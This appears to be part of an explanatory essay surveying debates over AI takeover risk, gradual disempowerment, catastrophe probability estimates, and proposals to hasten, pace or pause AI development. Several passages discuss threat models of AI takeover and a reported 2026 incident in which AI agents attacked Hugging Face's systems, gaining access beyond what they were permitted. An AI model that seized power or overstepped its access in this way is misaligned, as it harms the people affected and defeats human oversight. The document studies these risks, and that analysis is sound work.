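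The same finding gives Amodei other reasons to worry. A model might learn from science fiction that AI is supposed to rebel, or decide it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. It might read that humans mistreat animals and conclude that exterminating humans is justified. He therefore rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but still considers misalignment a real risk. This position is reasonable, since theory alone has often predicted AI behaviour badly, which is a reason to doubt reassuring theories as well as alarming ones.

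Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. In that situation, anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He and Wiblin list the advantages Christiano thinks AI would have in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. They say the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents neither saw humans as obstacles nor aimed to take over completely. Those exceptions are large because they distinguish cheating on a test from trying to overthrow a government.

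People who fear a takeover also disagree about what would follow it. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, during the takeover or soon afterwards if humans could not keep the environment habitable. He would regard the end of human self-determination as terrible even if everyone survived. Kokotajlo said that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI unless companies slow down substantially, correcting Patel, who had introduced him as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo and Erdil also discussed how well AI systems would treat people once AI systems far outnumbered them, and how useful the niceness of present models is for predicting this.

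### Losing power without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if no AI system attacked them. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work more cheaply, organisations that rely on people will lose ground to those that don't, and people will have less power to make demands.

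A government that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from workers has to listen to them, because a general strike could bankrupt it. If AI companies later provided 90 per cent of the revenue, the same strike would threaten at most a tenth of it, and the government would have more reason to listen to the companies. Some oil-rich states already show part of this pattern, because their rulers depend little on taxing citizens.

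In this scenario, people could lose their jobs even if every AI system were aligned with its owner, because an owner who kept human staff out of kindness would lose business to one who replaced them. Google DeepMind's plan explicitly leaves such structural risks to others. One objection is that citizens could secure their incomes and rights by law while governments still need them, since retired people do no paid work and still have plenty of political power. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire one day, and nobody knows how secure those rights would be if governments needed hardly anyone. No country has gone through the whole process, so this forecast rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

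People could lose power much faster if a small group took it. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outmanoeuvre the others. Someone with secret access to a far better model could use it to persuade key officials. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Coups need soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, but a ruler whose AI runs the police and the ministries would need far fewer of them.

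AI that obeys its user perfectly would help such a ruler. An AI system that held to principles, as Pachocki defines value alignment, might refuse to help. But its designers would have to decide which orders it may refuse, without making it resist legitimate attempts to correct it. Some critics think human power is the only real danger. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denies that superintelligence is coming and says the risk is the "technofascists", not the software.

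Kurzweil and Altman both want to distribute AI's powers widely to make it harder for one group to dominate, but this would also give more people the means to cause destruction. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Wide access is therefore safer in cybersecurity, where attack and defence can both move at software speed, than in biology.

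### What the probabilities refer to

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from under 1 per cent to over 50 per cent. In the AI Impacts survey of late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked a different group how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Either the wording or the difference between the groups must have affected the answers.

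The survey also shows that the labels "optimist" and "pessimist" describe people poorly. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something as bad as extinction.

Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is often quoted without its date or the question he was answering. Common Dreams gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. News reports of a BBC radio interview in December 2024 added that this could happen within 30 years.

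According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which cites Gizmodo, in September 2026 Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. On 9 November, in the first of his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, but gave no number and said that any number would express someone's subjective opinion. He compared the risk to a coin flip only if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He did not expect them to do that, so he hoped the real risk was much lower, but he still thought it exceptionally high. Wiblin, introducing the lectures, put the risk at perhaps 50 per cent without significant extra precautions, which is a looser condition than Christiano's.

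BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "material risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 18 months. A month earlier, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he saw a real chance that within the same period people would be dealing with AI they could hardly defeat if it turned on them. The two forecasts differ because AI could become that powerful without ever turning on anyone.

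| Who and when | Event | Condition | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | None | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | None | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | None stated | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | The same, through failure to control AI | None | None stated | 10% (median) |
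| Hinton, December 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | None stated | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies | Somebody builds superintelligence | None stated | The most likely outcome |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | None stated | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Fastest and easiest development | None stated | About a coin flip |
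| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Loss of control to misaligned AI | No substantial slowdown | A couple of years | Probable |

The 2022 figures come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which months of argument barely changed either group's view.

Christiano's 15 per cent falls within Hinton's range, but it covers three years and Hinton's covers thirty. A constant risk of 15 per cent every three years would compound to about 80 per cent over thirty years. The two forecasts also concern different events, because people could lose control and still survive.

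The conditions a forecast assumes matter just as much. Suppose someone puts the risk at 50 per cent if the world builds AI as fast as possible and at 10 per cent otherwise, and thinks the fast path has a one in four chance. Her overall estimate is 20 per cent. If newspapers quoted both the 50 and the 20 without their conditions, readers could think the figures came from two people who disagree.

The figures are more informative when people answer the same question more than once. Christiano said in November that his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration in AI progress had risen from one half to about two-thirds in two months, though he had low confidence in the data. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5 and 10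 per cent. Expecting AI sooner evidently did not make the typical researcher more pessimistic about the outcome.

A rough estimate can also be enough to show that a risk deserves attention. With eight billion people alive, even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent corresponds to an expected loss of about 30 million lives, though it does not show which policy would reduce the risk.

### AI as normal technology

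In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopian and catastrophic forecasts. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform society over decades, because inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them and reorganising work around them are separate steps, each with its own delays. Electricity took about 40 years to transform factories. Owners gained little from replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor, and had to redesign their buildings and working methods around many small motors.

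Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people can limit the power they give AI systems through access controls, audits, monitoring and fail-safes, without first solving alignment. They expect much human work to shift to supervising AI. They would rather make society resilient to failures than restrict who may have the technology, partly because restrictions would concentrate power.

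Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to advance faster than its use, so steep progress on tests is compatible with their forecast. Infobae reports that Christiano cited a test made of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. The share that AI completed acceptably had risen in a year from less than 2 per cent to around 40 per cent. The forecast would be weakened if businesses replaced freelancers with AI just as quickly.

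Amodei accepts much of their reasoning about delays. He thinks physical processes and human institutions will hold AI back at first, but that it will increasingly find ways around them. For example, it could develop laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, or help make clinical trials more efficient. This is why he expects a century of progress in biology within a decade, while they expect change to take decades. Chan and colleagues also accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation could prevent even superhuman AI from speeding up technology much.

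Slow adoption protects people only from AI that somebody has to adopt. A hospital can take ten years to approve a diagnostic system, but AI companies can use a better model in their own research almost immediately. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need anyone to buy them or give them permission. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach implies that the attack was a failure of ordinary security, that better isolation and monitoring can fix such failures, and that defenders will have capable AI too. This is convincing for agents like those of 2026, which gained access to one company's systems, but less so for a system that could gain power faster than people could take it away.

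## Whether to hasten, pace or stop

People can agree about what machines will be able to do and still give opposite advice about how fast to build them. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Kurzweil disagreed in this way in 2000, and most of their arguments have reappeared in the dispute over AI.

### Joy and Kurzweil on giving up technologies

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, took Kurzweil's forecasts seriously and thought computers would probably be powerful enough to realise them by 2030. He was frightened that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could all copy themselves. A single escaped replicator could become millions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Small groups might also build one from knowledge alone, without the rare materials that nuclear weapons need.

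Joy rejected the defences he considered. Drexler had suggested an artificial immune system of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, but Joy objected that it might malfunction and attack the living world. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally because they were hard to develop but easy for others to copy. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons but secretly kept developing them. Joy recognised that governments would find it harder to check compliance when a technology was mainly commercial.

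In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real but argued that abandoning whole fields would deny treatments to millions of people with cancer and other diseases, and would be economic suicide for any company or country that tried it. He also argued that a ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. He was somewhat reassured by the record of computer viruses, which he estimated had done damage worth less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. The comparison is reasonable for dangers that people can recover from, but not for an attack that nobody survives, because there would be no chance to improve defences afterwards.

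Fine-grained relinquishment requires a line between dangerous work and useful work. Kurzweil could draw one for nanotechnology, but it is harder to draw for AI because the programming skills that let a model automate AI research are also the ones customers pay for.

### The case for haste

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives a mathematical version of Kurzweil's argument about the sick. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, average life expectancy still rises as long as (1 − x) × 1,400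 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

This is only the break-even point for average life expectancy. Few people would swap the 40 years they expect for a 3 per cent chance of 1,400, and Bostrom's later models allow for that reluctance. The threshold also depends on superintelligence curing ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

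People can also launch later, when research has made it safer. Suppose a share m of people die each year, and launching after t years would kill everyone with probability P(t). A typical person's chance of living to see a successful launch is then

S(t) = (1 − m)^t × [1 − P(t)]

Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than the percentage of people who die in that year. Suppose the risk of failure is 20 per cent today and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting one year then raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 per cent, a relative gain of 2.5 per cent. Bostrom's figure of 40 years of remaining life implies a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, so the gain and the loss almost cancel.

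That death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is too high for short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of the population. Most deaths come in old age, so 2.5 per cent is closer to an average over the rest of people's lives. The table shows the best delay at each rate if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Risk if launched today | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.75% die each year |
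|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | None | 10 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 19 years |

The longer waits in the last column are somewhat overstated, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged. Even so, choosing a different death rate can change the advice from launching immediately to waiting a decade.

Bostrom's own models include more factors, such as how much better life would become and how much people discount the distant future. In these models, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he often favours building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. This relies on developers being able to contain the system during the pause, but most of the agents that attacked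 Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI had not released.

The calculation also depends on a person-affecting view of ethics, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. If future generations count too, extinction destroys far more than the lives of eight billion people. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays could then be worthwhile. He left future generations out of the new paper, and in a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom read the paper as mostly favouring a rush, and called such accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. His worry is fair as a concern about how people will use the paper, though the same reasoning supports years of delay if the risk is high enough.

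Competition gives people another reason to hurry. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), writing for MIRI, want a worldwide halt, but they estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. This is a good argument against a unilateral pause, but it doesn't weaken the case for an international one.

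Pachocki (quoted in Willison, 2026) considers defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, because powerful AI could protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will be enough. Biological attacks may be too hard to defend against, and even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get capable AI before defenders finish repairing their systems.

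### The case for delay

Many alignment researchers want more time because their work is far from finished and faster progress in capabilities shortens the time they have. In the table, each year of waiting is assumed to remove a tenth of the risk. But if AI systems keep improving during that year, results about the old systems may not apply to the new ones, and the wait may remove no risk. A delay is therefore useful only if it slows capability research more than it slows alignment research.

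A mistaken delay is also easier to correct than a mistaken launch, because nobody can reverse a launch that kills everyone. People can end a pause that proves unnecessary, although ending it doesn't help anyone who died in the meantime.

### Proposals for slowing down

| Proposal | What would slow or stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Until it is safe to continue, possibly decades |
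| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Mainly progress in algorithms | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet; governments would develop ways to slow AI | Not specified |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The pace of the most advanced AI, if companies and countries coordinate | Not specified |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Development of the most advanced models | Until shared safety bars exist |

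Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but not for smaller ones, and people could keep using existing AI. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building.

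Scher and colleagues dislike banning research but consider it necessary, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in just over four years a developer could match the results of a training run of 10²⁴ operations with one of 10²², which needs no approval. They do not count on AI to shorten the halt by doing the alignment research, since the early systems might be misaligned themselves.

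The AI Futures Project offers its scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments let companies build many data centres but hold back algorithms. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also force AI companies to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo wants to use the extra decade to solve alignment and avoid concentrating power in a few hands. The scenario also includes a longer pause, "Plan S", which its authors think might be even better.

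A reader of the announcement objected that researchers who publish freely may discover an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers can say would probably make it harder for the public to assess the risks. The newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41* calls the plan's economics absurd because output grows 50 per cent in 2032 and an average of 100 per cent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 per cent. This is a serious problem for the scenario's picture of the 2030s, but it matters less to the case for a deal, which would be worth having even if the economy grew much more slowly.

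The employees of AI companies who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI. They said the world lacked those means (Fortune, 2026) and that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Willison counted 1,324 signers, including Amodei and Pachocki. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter and that it noticeably increased his hope of survival. Fist and Khan, who work on US policy, said that people need to settle what "pacing" means before deciding what the government should do.

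In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. Pachocki wants slowdowns until companies have common minimum safety standards for going further.

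Such standards may be hard to agree on. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for starting recursive self-improvement. Suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the resulting AI would not send out space probes and take over most of the universe. He thinks the members disagreed so widely because they were imagining different outcomes.

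Political demands have become stronger since October. In November, Common Dreams reported on a London march against the threat of human extinction from AI and on new calls in Congress for a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and Sanders was still urging Congress to act. When Wang called for the industry to change course, the statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down.

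### Conitzer's game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Conitzer examined whether this situation is a prisoner's dilemma. In his game, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts it gains 1 but causes expected damage r to both players.

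If both players start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2r. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0.

| Assumption | Both start | Only one starts (starter, other) | Neither starts | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage adds up, r = ¼ | ½ each | ¾, −¼ | 0 each | Both gain by starting |
| Damage adds up, r = ¾ | −½ each | ¼, −¾ | 0 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
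| Damage adds up, r = 3/2 | −2 each | −½, −3/2 | 0 each | Neither has a reason to start |
| Damage does not add up, r = 3/2 | −½ each | −½, −3/2 | 0 each | Stag hunt |

When the damage is additive, starting changes a player's own score by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. Each player therefore starts if r is below 1, but when r is above ½, both would be better off if neither started. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between ½ and 1.

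A second attempt might add no danger, because recursive self-improvement might either always end in disaster or never do so. Each player then gets 1 − r if both start. At r = 3/2, a player does best by refraining if the other refrains and by starting if the other starts, which game theorists call a stag hunt. No value of r produces a prisoner's dilemma here, because whenever starting alone is worthwhile, both players are also better off if both start than if neither does.

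An agreement needs penalties if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because players gain by cheating. In a stag hunt, reliable inspections may be enough, since each player wants to keep the agreement as long as the other does. But one optimistic player can make the agreement fail. A player who believes r is ¼ will start whatever the other does, and then even a player who believes r is 3/2 does better by starting too, because the danger is already there. Conitzer suspects that companies could also reach the bad outcome out of habit, since they have always pushed ahead with less dangerous AI.

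### Objections to a pause

Critics of Joy doubted that anyone could enforce relinquishment. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect, and that coercion would turn Joy's utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". Scher and colleagues reply that the most advanced AI requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research. Inspectors could track the chips and interview the researchers. They accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence. This reply will persuade only those who think superintelligence is coming, because anyone else will see harm in the surveillance and no benefit.

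Hardware may also accumulate during a pause. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year for three years while nobody trained larger models, companies would have eight times as much computing power when they resumed, and progress might jump. Scher and colleagues would let people keep chips for running existing AI, so their plan does not remove this danger. They admit that a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain could add a decade or more to the time this would take, but they chose the milder plan as a political compromise. Postponing the agreement would not avoid the problem, because chips are already spreading and will be harder to track as their number grows.

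A pause might also come before the public is ready for it. Patel headlined his conversation with Kokotajlo and Erdil "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", and according to one of its headings, Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. An unpopular pause could collapse and make it harder to win support for another when the danger is closer. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments will have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as support grows.

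Erdil's forecast leaves years to build support, while Kokotajlo's leaves very little time. But according to Patel, both agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty.
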